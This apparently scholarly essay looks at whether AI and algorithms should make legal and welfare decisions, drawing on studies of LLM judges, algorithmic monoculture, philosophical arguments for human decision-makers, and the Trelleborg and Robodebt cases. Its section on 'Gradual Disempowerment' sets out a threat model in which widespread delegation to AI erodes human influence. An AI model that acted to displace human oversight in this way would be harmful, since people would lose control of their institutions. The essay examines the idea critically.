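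The models applied the law correctly every time, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. That is impressive, but the question had only two possible answers. If judges gave the "correct" one less than half the time, some of them may have read the standard differently from the researchers rather than made a mistake. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that a standard leaves judges some discretion.

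Broader legal tasks have produced worse results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. The best model tested was probably GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date, so the results are better evidence of how hard the task is than of what current models can do.

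*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports the comparison most relevant to the waiver question. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to be just. Adding precedents had little effect, unlike in *Judge AI*, so the influence of precedent may depend on the type of case. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid.

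The wording of an office's instructions therefore matters. A model told to "apply the hardship provision" might behave very differently from one told to "decide what is fair", even if the managers who wrote the prompts meant the same thing.

### Consistent answers can still be biased

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. But a model can give nearly the same answer each time it is given the same file and still change its answer when the evidence is reordered. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases, placing the incriminating evidence before or after the exonerating evidence and asking for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. The order affected GPT-4o's ratings, as it had affected people's in an earlier study. It also affected ratings from GPT-5.2, a model from December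 2025, though less. Telling the models to deliberate carefully didn't reliably remove the effect.

The five models in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) were less influenced than people by prestigious credentials, but they showed a stronger "virtuous victim effect", the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found inconsistency and bias across 16 models, and neither larger nor newer models were significantly fairer. Models that predicted outcomes more accurately were more biased, possibly because the real judgments they were predicting were also biased.

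In mock sexual-assault trials, language models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for conviction, according to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*. A higher threshold also means acquitting more guilty people, so this doesn't make the models better jurors.

### What the decisions are scored against

Researchers need a common measure to compare the accuracy of human and algorithmic decisions. In the bail study, the measure was whether released defendants came to court. But a bail decision also depends on how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted, and court records can't settle that. *Judging facts, judging norms* makes a related point about courts that use factual predictions of reoffending to reach judgements about what ought to happen.

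When researchers have no outcome to measure accuracy against, they often measure it against human opinion. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and several models sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average instead. All the models were closer to that average than the judges typically were, and the researchers suggest that models can therefore sentence more accurately than people.

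The conclusion is too strong because the test treats the judges' average as the correct sentence. Suppose five judges choose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, which average 8, and a model always chooses 7. Measured against that average, the model is off by 1 year and the judges by a mean of 2.4, so the model scores better. If the right sentence is 12 years, the model is off by 5 and the judges by a mean of only 4. A program that always printed the judges' average would get a perfect score on this test, whether or not the average was just.

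Another approach is to ask experts which answer they prefer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had law professors compare answers written for contract law students without knowing who or what wrote them. According to Stanford University (2026), the 16 professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is good evidence that the models could tutor students. But if professors disagree about what contract law should be, their preferences show which view is popular, and they may prefer a well-written answer partly for its style.

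Some tests don't need a correct answer because they check whether a decision changes when a detail that shouldn't matter is changed. People still have to agree on which details shouldn't matter. Katz describes an experiment in which judges were more likely to discharge credit-card debt run up while caring for a sick relative than debt from a Spring Break trip. If the law makes the reason for the debt irrelevant, treating the two differently is bias, but an official deciding whether special circumstances justify a waiver should consider that someone was caring for a sick relative.

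The same disagreement affects what we should conclude from *Judge AI*. Posner and Saran suggest that if experienced judges are better than students, then a model that resembles students is probably a worse judge. This doesn't follow, because judges may be better than students at most of the job and still worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. *Judge AI* itself is more careful, and concludes that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

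Noise is easier to measure than accuracy because you don't need to know the right answer. The benefits office could give twenty officials the same fifty files and see how much their waiver decisions differed. It would almost certainly find that a program's decisions varied less. But a program that refused every waiver would have no noise, even if many of those refusals were wrong. The office can measure the noise in the formula but not the bias, so it can't calculate the total error.

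Variation between judgements counts as noise only if they should have been identical. When a full waiver and a half waiver are on a par, two officials who choose differently may both have decided well. Posner doesn't want a model to settle close calls in court: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### When every institution uses the same model

People who deal with an office usually benefit when its decisions are consistent, but consistency across many institutions can harm them, because a person wrongly rejected by one may have nowhere else to go.

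Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. The lenders then all buy the same program, which wrongly refuses only 5%. Each lender now makes half as many wrong refusals, but 5,000 in every 100,000 good applicants are refused by all five.

Human mistakes are never fully independent, since lenders read the same credit records and often share the same prejudices, so the real difference is smaller than in this example. Varied judgement also gives bad applicants more chances to be accepted. If each of five lenders independently accepts 10% of bad applicants, about 41% will be accepted by at least one lender, compared with 10% if all five use the same program with the same accuracy.

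Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can also be worse for the institutions that use it. In their model of hiring, each firm can do better by adopting the more accurate algorithm, yet the firms together can end up with worse employees than if they had judged candidates separately. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for tasks such as speech recognition and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Different products may therefore provide less variety than one would expect from their number.

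Language models differ on some contested legal questions. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is itself a legal judgement, because different models' answers favour different sides of the old debate about whether a contract is a promise or an option to pay damages instead. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, but the point is sound if the models really differ this way. A court system that bought one model for all its judges would be taking a side, perhaps without any judge having considered the question.

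The woman with the benefit debt can't take her case to four other offices, since only one agency can waive the debt. Her second chance is to have a tribunal review the decision. If the tribunal used the same model as the office, it would probably repeat most of the office's mistakes, and she would lose the chance of someone seeing her circumstances differently.

One advantage of a shared error is that fixing it once fixes it everywhere. When researchers found the flaw in the hospital algorithm, they could work with a single manufacturer on a better target, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would have taken years. But somebody has to notice the error first. Disagreement between officials at least suggests that a question needs another look, and a model that gives every office the same answer removes that clue.

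## Reasons for keeping a person in charge when a machine decides as well

Suppose the benefits office tests a program on thousands of old waiver requests, and experienced officials judge its decisions to be as good as their colleagues'. The program is also cheaper and more consistent. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, would apply a similar test even to courts. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Volokh sees no good reason to insist on a human judge if a machine's judgments persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human ones do.

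When a program decides as well as an official, anyone who wants the official to decide needs a reason other than the program's mistakes. Some of the usual reasons turn out to be objections to the quality of the program's decisions.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. He thought of it as a parody. But people confided in it, and medical journals published articles about how clinics might use better versions to treat hundreds of patients at once. This alarmed him, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what people should not hand over to computers.

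According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, Weizenbaum separates deciding, which is a computation that someone can program, from choosing, which takes judgement. (His "choosing" is close to what von Foerster calls "deciding".) The distinction doesn't show by itself that choices must stay with people, because a machine that only calculates might still pick the option that a wise person would choose. Weizenbaum accepted this. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric judgements, and sometimes correct ones, but insists that "they ought not be given such tasks". His argument is roughly this:

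1. A computer learns about the world in a different way from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns, however powerful it becomes.
2. Decisions about those concerns should rest on grounds that people can accept.
3. Even when a computer decides correctly, it does so on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept".
4. So people should not give it those decisions.

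John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", disliked Weizenbaum's book. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, and that anyone who took him literally would have to give up medicine and experimental biology. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) protested that McCarthy had misread him, that he had never claimed computers can't reason as powerfully as people, and that he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on their intelligence.

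McCarthy gave a counterexample to the first premise. Deaf-blind people experience the world very differently, yet they can develop views of it that are surprisingly similar to everyone else's (McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*). This shows that someone can understand others despite very different experience. But deaf-blind people still have human bodies and families, so it doesn't show that a computer could understand people equally well.

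Weizenbaum and McCarthy also argued about machine psychotherapy. Weizenbaum pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects. McCarthy replied that lobotomy doesn't cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He had no therapy program to recommend and thought work on one was premature, but he asked whether it would be immoral to build one if researchers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as they would any treatment.

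McCarthy's argument is more convincing where patients are concerned. If computer therapy damages their view of themselves, a good trial could detect the damage, and the machine would then not be as good as a therapist. Weizenbaum's stronger claim is that computer therapy would change the image of what it means to be human and do unacceptable harm to human culture. A trial that compares two groups of patients would miss a change that affected everyone. However, Weizenbaum presents this claim as a belief, and the only evidence in his reply is the comparison with surgeons who come to see everyone as an object.

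### Answering to the person affected

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a right to a human decision in some cases. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right and has little reason to care whether a doctor or a program made it. But Tasioulas thinks a defendant sentenced by a machine loses something important, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's.

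One of his reasons is that several values matter at once. A decision about bail involves the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants, as well as the risk that the defendant will abscond. He complains that supporters of algorithms ignore everything except the risk. This is a good objection to many comparisons between judges and algorithms, but it concerns how people measured the results. A program that decided bail as well as a judge would have to take account of the dependants too.

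His other reasons concern the process. A defendant should get an explanation that justifies the decision, but a program can be right for irrelevant reasons. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by relying on whether there was snow in the picture. Lex Machina predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, but it uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms, which would not justify a ruling.

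But people can also be right or wrong for reasons they don't mention. The judges in Spamann and Kloehn's war-crimes experiment were influenced by the defendant's character but left it out of their written reasons. An office could also require a program to apply stated rules and print each step, which would make its reasons easier to check than an official's. The need for explanation is therefore a reason to reject any decision-maker whose reasoning is hidden, including some people.

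Answerability is harder for a machine to supply. Tasioulas's argument about criminal sentences goes roughly like this:

1. Punishing someone treats her as a rational agent who is responsible for what she did.
2. The fullest form of this respect requires a sentencer who can also take responsibility for punishing her.
3. A program can't take responsibility. Its designers can, but their responsibility is remote from her case and spread over many people.
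4. So a sentence from a program lacks something valuable, even if it is the correct sentence.

Tasioulas poses the second premise as a question, and it is the easiest to doubt. Another difficulty is that many human decisions don't involve this kind of responsibility either. A debtor who is refused a waiver may get an unsigned letter from an official she will never meet. Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he compares machines with idealised judges. He replies that people can at least hope for explanation, answerability and solidarity from human decision-makers, but can't intelligibly hope for them from AI systems. This hope is a reason to employ officials only if the office gives them time to read the files and requires them to explain themselves.

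### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes a good or bad outcome and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that designers normally answer for a machine's errors because they control how it works. Designers lose some of that control when a machine learns from experience. Matthias concluded that society must either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up the convenience of such machines.

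Several gaps in responsibility can occur at once. Suppose the program wrongly refuses the woman's waiver and she loses her home. According to a report for the European Commission that Danaher discusses, there may be nobody to give a public account of what happened, nobody to blame and nobody to compensate her. There may also be nobody with a duty to prevent the next case, and nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility for what the machine does.

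Some of these gaps are harder to close than others. A parliament can order the office to pay compensation regardless of who was at fault, and it can give a named official the duty to monitor the program, but it can't make anyone blameworthy by passing a law. An official who is named but had no real control over the program may be only a scapegoat.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard doubts that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that either someone can trace the harm to a person, who is then responsible, or there is no suitable person to blame and it is a mistake to demand one. This is a good reply to someone who insists on blame after an unforeseeable accident. It is less convincing when an office chose not to keep a person who understood the cases. Weizenbaum raised this worry in 1972, when he wrote that if nobody is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging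 it either. This would be another of the escapes from responsibility that von Foerster criticised, except that people can still question whoever installed the machine.

### Mercy and cases that no rule foresaw

Tasioulas thinks the common view that a machine can't show mercy often rests on a mistake. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, for example, described an AI judge as "fixed and remorseless, an infernal machine". Mercy means treating someone more leniently than she deserves, out of charitable concern for her welfare, and there are reasons for it, such as repentance or an abusive childhood. A programmer could therefore make a system give suitably merciful sentences.

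He argues that these sentences would still lack part of what makes mercy valuable. A human judge can think that she might have done the same if she had grown up in the defendant's home. A program can't, because it doesn't share the human condition, so the same short sentence would mean something different coming from it. This is plausible in a courtroom, where the defendant hears the judge speak. It matters less in a benefits office, where a debtor might reasonably prefer a waiver from a program to a sympathetic refusal from a person.

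The argument from unforeseen cases starts from Hart's point that no rule-maker can foresee every case. It adds that somebody must notice when a case falls outside what the rule-maker had in mind, and concludes that a person should be there to do so. The obvious objection is that a program that decides as well as officials do must already be handling the exceptions.

The office only knows that the program did as well as officials on old cases. Suppose a flood destroys a town's records and a thousand debtors can no longer prove what they earned. The test doesn't show how the program would treat them. An official might get it wrong too, but she could tell her manager that the usual method no longer makes sense. This uncertainty about new kinds of cases gives the office a practical reason to keep some experienced officials. They would need to decide enough cases to stay experienced, but not all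 of them.

### Authority over the rules

A different argument concerns who may decide what the rules should be:

1. Several hardship rules are defensible, and people who disagree about them will have to live under the same one.
2. Citizens count as free and equal partly because they share in making the rules that bind them.
3. They don't share in making a rule if a machine, or the experts who run it, chooses it for them.
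4. So citizens or their representatives should choose the rule, even if a machine would choose an equally good one.

Tasioulas makes much of this argument in his 2022 essay. He accepts that participation can improve decisions but also values it for other reasons, and he warns against turning political judgements into questions of technical expertise.

An opponent can reply that democracies already delegate to unelected people. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and a parliament could let a program set the hardship rule in the same way. The reply works if the parliament states the program's purpose, can see what it does and can take the power back, because people then keep the final authority. If the program became so complicated that no member could tell what changing it would do, parliament's vote on it would be a formality.

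This is the best argument for reserving the rule question for people. It is a much weaker argument for reserving the waiver question, because most debtors have never had a vote on other people's waivers. If a parliament understood what a program would do and authorised it to grant waivers, the program's decisions would have at least as much democratic backing as those of an unelected official who applies her own idea of hardship.

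### Danaher's case for handing over tragic choices

Danaher thinks responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. His examples are tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and whoever decides has to sacrifice one of them. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Some philosophers deny that she faces a real dilemma, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others would save whichever patient stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher thinks neither answer fits how such choices feel to the people who make them. The doctor may do nothing wrong and still feel that she has failed the patient who died.

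His argument runs as follows:

1. Tragic choices are common, and whatever someone decides leaves a moral stain.
2. People can tell themselves there was no conflict, which is comforting but false. They can face the choice and bear the guilt, and others may then blame them unfairly. Or they can pass the choice to somebody else, who suffers instead.
3. A machine can take over the choice and, as far as anyone knows, feels no distress.
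4. So handing the choice to a machine can spare people a real cost, but only if nobody then insists on finding a person to hold responsible.

He illustrates the second premise with social media moderators, who look at traumatising material so that other users don't have to. He limits the argument to reliable machines that take the competing obligations into account. He concedes that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral choices themselves.

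One of the four objections Danaher considers is that a lottery would do the same job. He agrees that it sometimes would, but when a health budget is divided between hospitals, people want the considerations weighed and not just a random result.

Another objection, from Ezio Di Nucci, is that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for the outcome. If a hospital's managers let a program divide the budget, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that deciding to delegate is separate from making the decision. Two farmers who can't agree how to split a field may go to an arbitrator so that the choice is no longer theirs. But the farmers have agreed to the arbitrator, who can also explain the result to them, whereas patients usually haven't agreed to the hospital's program.

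The third objection is that companies would use the argument to avoid responsibility for their own decisions, by calling an ordinary choice tragic and blaming the machine. In response, Danaher proposes a public discussion before anyone delegates a decision to a machine, and an insurance fund to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

Finally, automation may make tragic choices harder to bear, because programmers have to state trade-offs that people previously left vague. Danaher replies that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing values, and that for tragic choices this can be an advantage. This is the weakest part of his case, because the opacity that protects the doctor from guilt also prevents the family of the patient who died from learning why, and the family had no say in that arrangement.

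Who gains from the relief therefore matters a great deal. Relief is a strong consideration when someone would otherwise have to choose which of her own relatives to save. In the benefits office, the official would escape an unpleasant task, but the debtor would still have to live with the result. Refusing a waiver is also part of the official's job, and the office can share out the difficult files or offer her support.

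### Huq's doubts and the charge of arbitrariness

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq considered whether a right to a human decision could rest on overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the need for the state to reason about each individual, or harms to third parties (*A Right to a Human Decision*, 2020). He found that none of these justifies a general right. Human decision-makers often fail to provide these things, and people can design automated procedures that provide some of them. Huq would restrict the use of machines where their technical limits require it, and otherwise give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

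A program is calibrated if outcomes occur at the rates it predicts. If it gives 100 debtors a 30% chance of losing their homes, about 30 of them will. Calibration would be valuable to a debtor, and courts could enforce it more easily than a right to solidarity. But even if the predictions were perfect, the office would still have to choose the threshold. Huq's article is a stronger argument against a general right to a human decision than against a narrower claim about decisions that aren't mainly predictions.

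A harsher criticism is that praise of human judgement protects the people who get to exercise it. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to leave less to judgement because he feared that "sinister interests" would bias it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make a related point when they write that "judgment is not the place to express your individuality". Asylum seekers' chances in Miami, for example, depended heavily on which judge heard their case.

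Tasioulas replies that some variation is acceptable because several decisions may be equally reasonable, as a full waiver and a half waiver can be. That can't excuse an official who waives more for people who remind her of her son. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of variation apart unless officials have to give reasons and someone compares those reasons. The critics are therefore right about discretion that nobody checks. People who defend a human decider on grounds of answerability should want those checks as much as the critics do.

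### Many small delegations

The arguments so far take one kind of decision at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers what might happen if people delegated thousands of kinds of decisions, each for a good reason. The argument has these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain. They also serve people because they need human work and cooperation.
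2. As AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more tasks, each organisation has a reason to use them, and those that hold back may lose out to competitors.
3. The less an institution needs people, the less it loses by ignoring them.
4. The institutions also influence each other. A company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence the state, which makes it harder for voters to correct the company.
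5. So people could permanently lose most of their influence, although nobody planned it and no AI system seized power.

If a minister orders the benefits office to collect every debt, including from people in hospital, some of its 500 officials will object, some will work slowly and one may tell a newspaper. A program would send all the collection letters by the evening. If the program decided individual waivers exactly as well as the officials, testing those decisions would not reveal this difference.

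One reply is that people would keep their votes and property, and machines that follow their instructions would make them more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal rights are enough once an institution no longer depends on the people who hold them. Political scientists have made a similar claim about states that fund themselves from oil and don't need to tax their citizens, though others dispute the evidence.

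Another reply is that AI could help citizens too, by reading budgets for them or detecting when an agency breaks its own rules. This could offset some of the loss, particularly if citizens' tools were as good as the government's. Governments can also take work back from AI if it goes badly, but only while people still know how to do it.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument doesn't identify which decisions to keep. Letting a program do the arithmetic for the income question takes very little influence away from anyone, and keeping one official in one office wouldn't make much difference if every other institution automated. Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough consequential decisions for humans, with each society largely free to choose which. This fits the argument from accumulation better than a separate right for each kind of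 decision, though nobody has worked out how many decisions would be enough. The argument's steps are also a forecast, and the later ones are much less certain than the earlier ones.

### What people say they want

Whether people prefer a human decision-maker depends heavily on the decision. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about managers or algorithms making decisions at work. They found the two equally fair for assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but found the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating staff.

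The Pew Research Center found a similar division among Americans in a survey published in 2023. Of those surveyed, 41% opposed AI reviewing job applications and 28% favoured it, while 71% opposed AI making the final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Many people evidently want something other than consistency from whoever hires them.

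These results don't show what people would want if the machine were equally accurate, because many people may doubt that it is. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray came closer to testing this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), which covered driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. They were more willing to accept a machine that only advised. Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist quoted by Tasioulas, would prefer an algorithm herself, but she says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even if the human might make more errors.

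Other evidence suggests that better procedures could weaken people's preference for human deciders. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge, but the gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or made its decisions easier to interpret. In politics, people don't always prefer human deciders. In a 2021 poll that Tasioulas cites, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI, though this may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of machines.

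All of these studies are at least three years old, and many of the people in them had probably never used a capable language model. Even a majority in a current study wouldn't settle whether people have a right to a human decision. But differences in what people want affect what form such a right should take. Tasioulas distinguishes a duty to let people opt out of an automated decision, a duty to let them appeal to a person, and a duty not to automate the decision at all. An opt-out would let Dhami choose the algorithm and the offenders choose a judge. It would do little to keep delegations from accumulating, because if nearly everyone took the faster automated decision, the office would soon have few officials left for the others to choose.

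## What happens to discretion when public administration is automated

When an office stops deciding cases one by one, somebody still has to settle what vague rules mean and what to do with people who don't fit them. In the invented benefits office, the official who read the woman's file did this. Researchers who followed real offices through automation found the same work being done elsewhere, for example in a software specification, an interview about job-hunting or a ministry's budget proposal.

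### From the counter to the computer

In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", public employees such as welfare workers and police officers who deal with people directly and have a lot of discretion over what those people get. He argued that they make policy as well as carry it out. A law may promise help to people in hardship, but if an official has forty files to get through by Friday, her habits for sorting them largely determine who gets it.

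Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how two Dutch agencies moved away from relying on officials' discretion. The officials who awarded student grants used to know many of the students. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, phoned students to ask how they were doing, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

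The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Printing from a template required standard categories, so the agency standardised the assessment and then the information it collected. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. Later, students began entering their own data, and the agency no longer needed most of the clerks. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, an official looks at a case only if somebody complains. The other staff design the system, manage the process or answer questions from the public.

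Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning. If the driver was fined and didn't pay, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider the circumstances. Since then, cameras have recorded most speeding and a computer has sent out fixed fines. The new law removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing.

Somebody still had to decide what the programs would count as income or as a household. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal staff and IT experts now make policy as caseworkers once did. The grants agency, for example, turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court rejected its interpretation of them. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects every claimant, not just those assigned to one caseworker, until somebody notices.

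The theory covers only large "decision-making factories" that apply a legal framework to thousands of cases, and it fits best where the law has an if-then form. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. Machine learning makes it harder to identify what a designer has decided. *Soul of a new machine*, a critical paper on self-learning algorithms in government, points out that people can't trace how such a system got from its data to its output. A court can reject a designer's written rule that household income includes a lodger's rent, but a designer who trains a model on old files may build in the same rule without knowing it.

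### Trelleborg and Danish child protection

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people, was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the benefit for people with no other support. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, interviewed its politicians, managers and caseworkers and followed an application through the system:

1. The applicant logs in, enters her household, income and expenses, and picks an appointment for the next day.
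2. A caseworker who specialises in finding people work meets her, and they agree on an activity plan.
3. A program logs into the case-management system as if it were a caseworker. It copies the figures, compares them with other agencies' data and checks whether she has a current plan.
4. The program issues a decision or leaves the case for a person to finish.

To build the program, the town filmed a caseworker at work and had the steps copied. According to the town, the program handled 30% of online applications entirely and 85% at least partly.

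Some of the discretion moved to the people who programmed these steps, as Bovens and Zouridis would expect. But caseworkers kept some in a different form, because they help decide what goes into the activity plan. Suppose one caseworker asks an applicant with a drinking problem to apply for ten jobs a week, and another sends a similar applicant to a clinic first. The first applicant is much more likely to break her plan and lose her benefit, even though the program applies the same test to both.

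A manager told the researchers that approvals are much easier to program than refusals, because an office can refuse someone for many reasons and has to justify whichever it uses. Experienced staff therefore still handled complicated refusals and appeals.

The staff were mostly positive. One caseworker said they could concentrate on the rules instead of on applicants who might be disappointed, angry or threatening. Applicants might not see that as an improvement, but the researchers didn't interview any. The Eticas Foundation, citing earlier work by AlgorithmWatch, says that the town cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3 and didn't tell applicants about the automation. The number of people on social assistance also fell. The municipality attributes this to people finding work, but some may have given up applying, and the totals don't show how many people did either.

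Results from other towns are similar and have a similar weakness. In *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism*, Svensson reports that caseworkers and team leaders in five Swedish municipalities said automation can leave more time for meeting clients and that they felt more secure in using their discretion. This is some evidence against *Digital discretion*, a review of earlier research that suggested technology tends to weaken professional values and relationships with clients. However, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*, many Swedish social workers objected to automation itself because they think a professional should assess each person who needs financial aid.

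Danish research gives more support to the objectors. Anette Petersen and colleagues (2020) studied discretion in child protection when Denmark's government wanted to simplify laws so that software could apply them. They concluded that caseworkers exercise discretion by consulting each other, and that nobody can turn this into code. If several professionals have to persuade each other before they act, a program that replaces them removes a check as well as a source of variation. People who distrust discretion often miss this because they imagine a single official following her own tastes, like the one who noticed the student's car. Trelleborg's experience doesn't contradict the Danish findings, because an allowance that depends on rent and income is much easier to standardise than a decision about a child at risk.

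Caseworkers can also take discretion back. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) describes how the Ontario government introduced welfare software partly because it thought caseworkers were too generous, and how caseworkers responded with complicated workarounds. Workarounds may help the client, but they make discretion harder to check. If a caseworker picks an inaccurate menu option because it produces the right payment, anyone who later audits the file will find a false record and no explanation.

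### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had underreported their earnings while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency inferred that the person had underreported and invited her to prove otherwise. If she didn't, it demanded repayment. (The agency's older practice of spreading a single pay across benefit fortnights was a separate error.)

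In a simplified example, a woman earns $2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and then has no work for 16. She claims benefit only for those 16 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income is $26,000, so the program treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150.

| | Her real earnings | Averaged earnings |
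|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit due over 16 fortnights | $9,600 | $2,800 |

The office paid her $9,600, which was correct, and now wants $6,800 back. The division is also correct, but averaging works only for someone who earns about the same all year. That is a strange assumption about people on benefits, many of whom are there because their work stopped. Peter Whiteford, an Australian professor who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is especially wrong for students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He told the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that when he first suspected in 2017 that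 the agency was averaging incomes this way, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to disprove the debt, although normally whoever claims that money is owed has to prove it. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, a recipient might have needed payslips from a job she had left five years earlier. If she had moved and never got the letter, the scheme used the average. This default probably mattered as much as the averaging, because it meant that a crude reason to check someone's file was enough to create a debt.

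By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Over its life, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or around $4,000 each (Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). People could appeal to a tribunal, but tribunals corrected only 0.05% of these errors, according to Bednarz and Zalnieriute's volume.

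Robodebt doesn't fit the usual account of automation and discretion. The income question, whether the woman was overpaid, has a definite answer, and no official had lawful discretion to settle it by averaging. The scheme replaced a question that was expensive to answer (what did she earn in this fortnight?) with one that cost almost nothing (what would she have earned if her income had been steady?). This choice was not made mainly by programmers, either. The department responsible for welfare policy had advised that using averages this way was unlawful, but the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

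The bodies that should have caught this relied on what officials told them. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the scheme was operating lawfully. It ran for more than two more years, until the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators can't be used in a criminal court.

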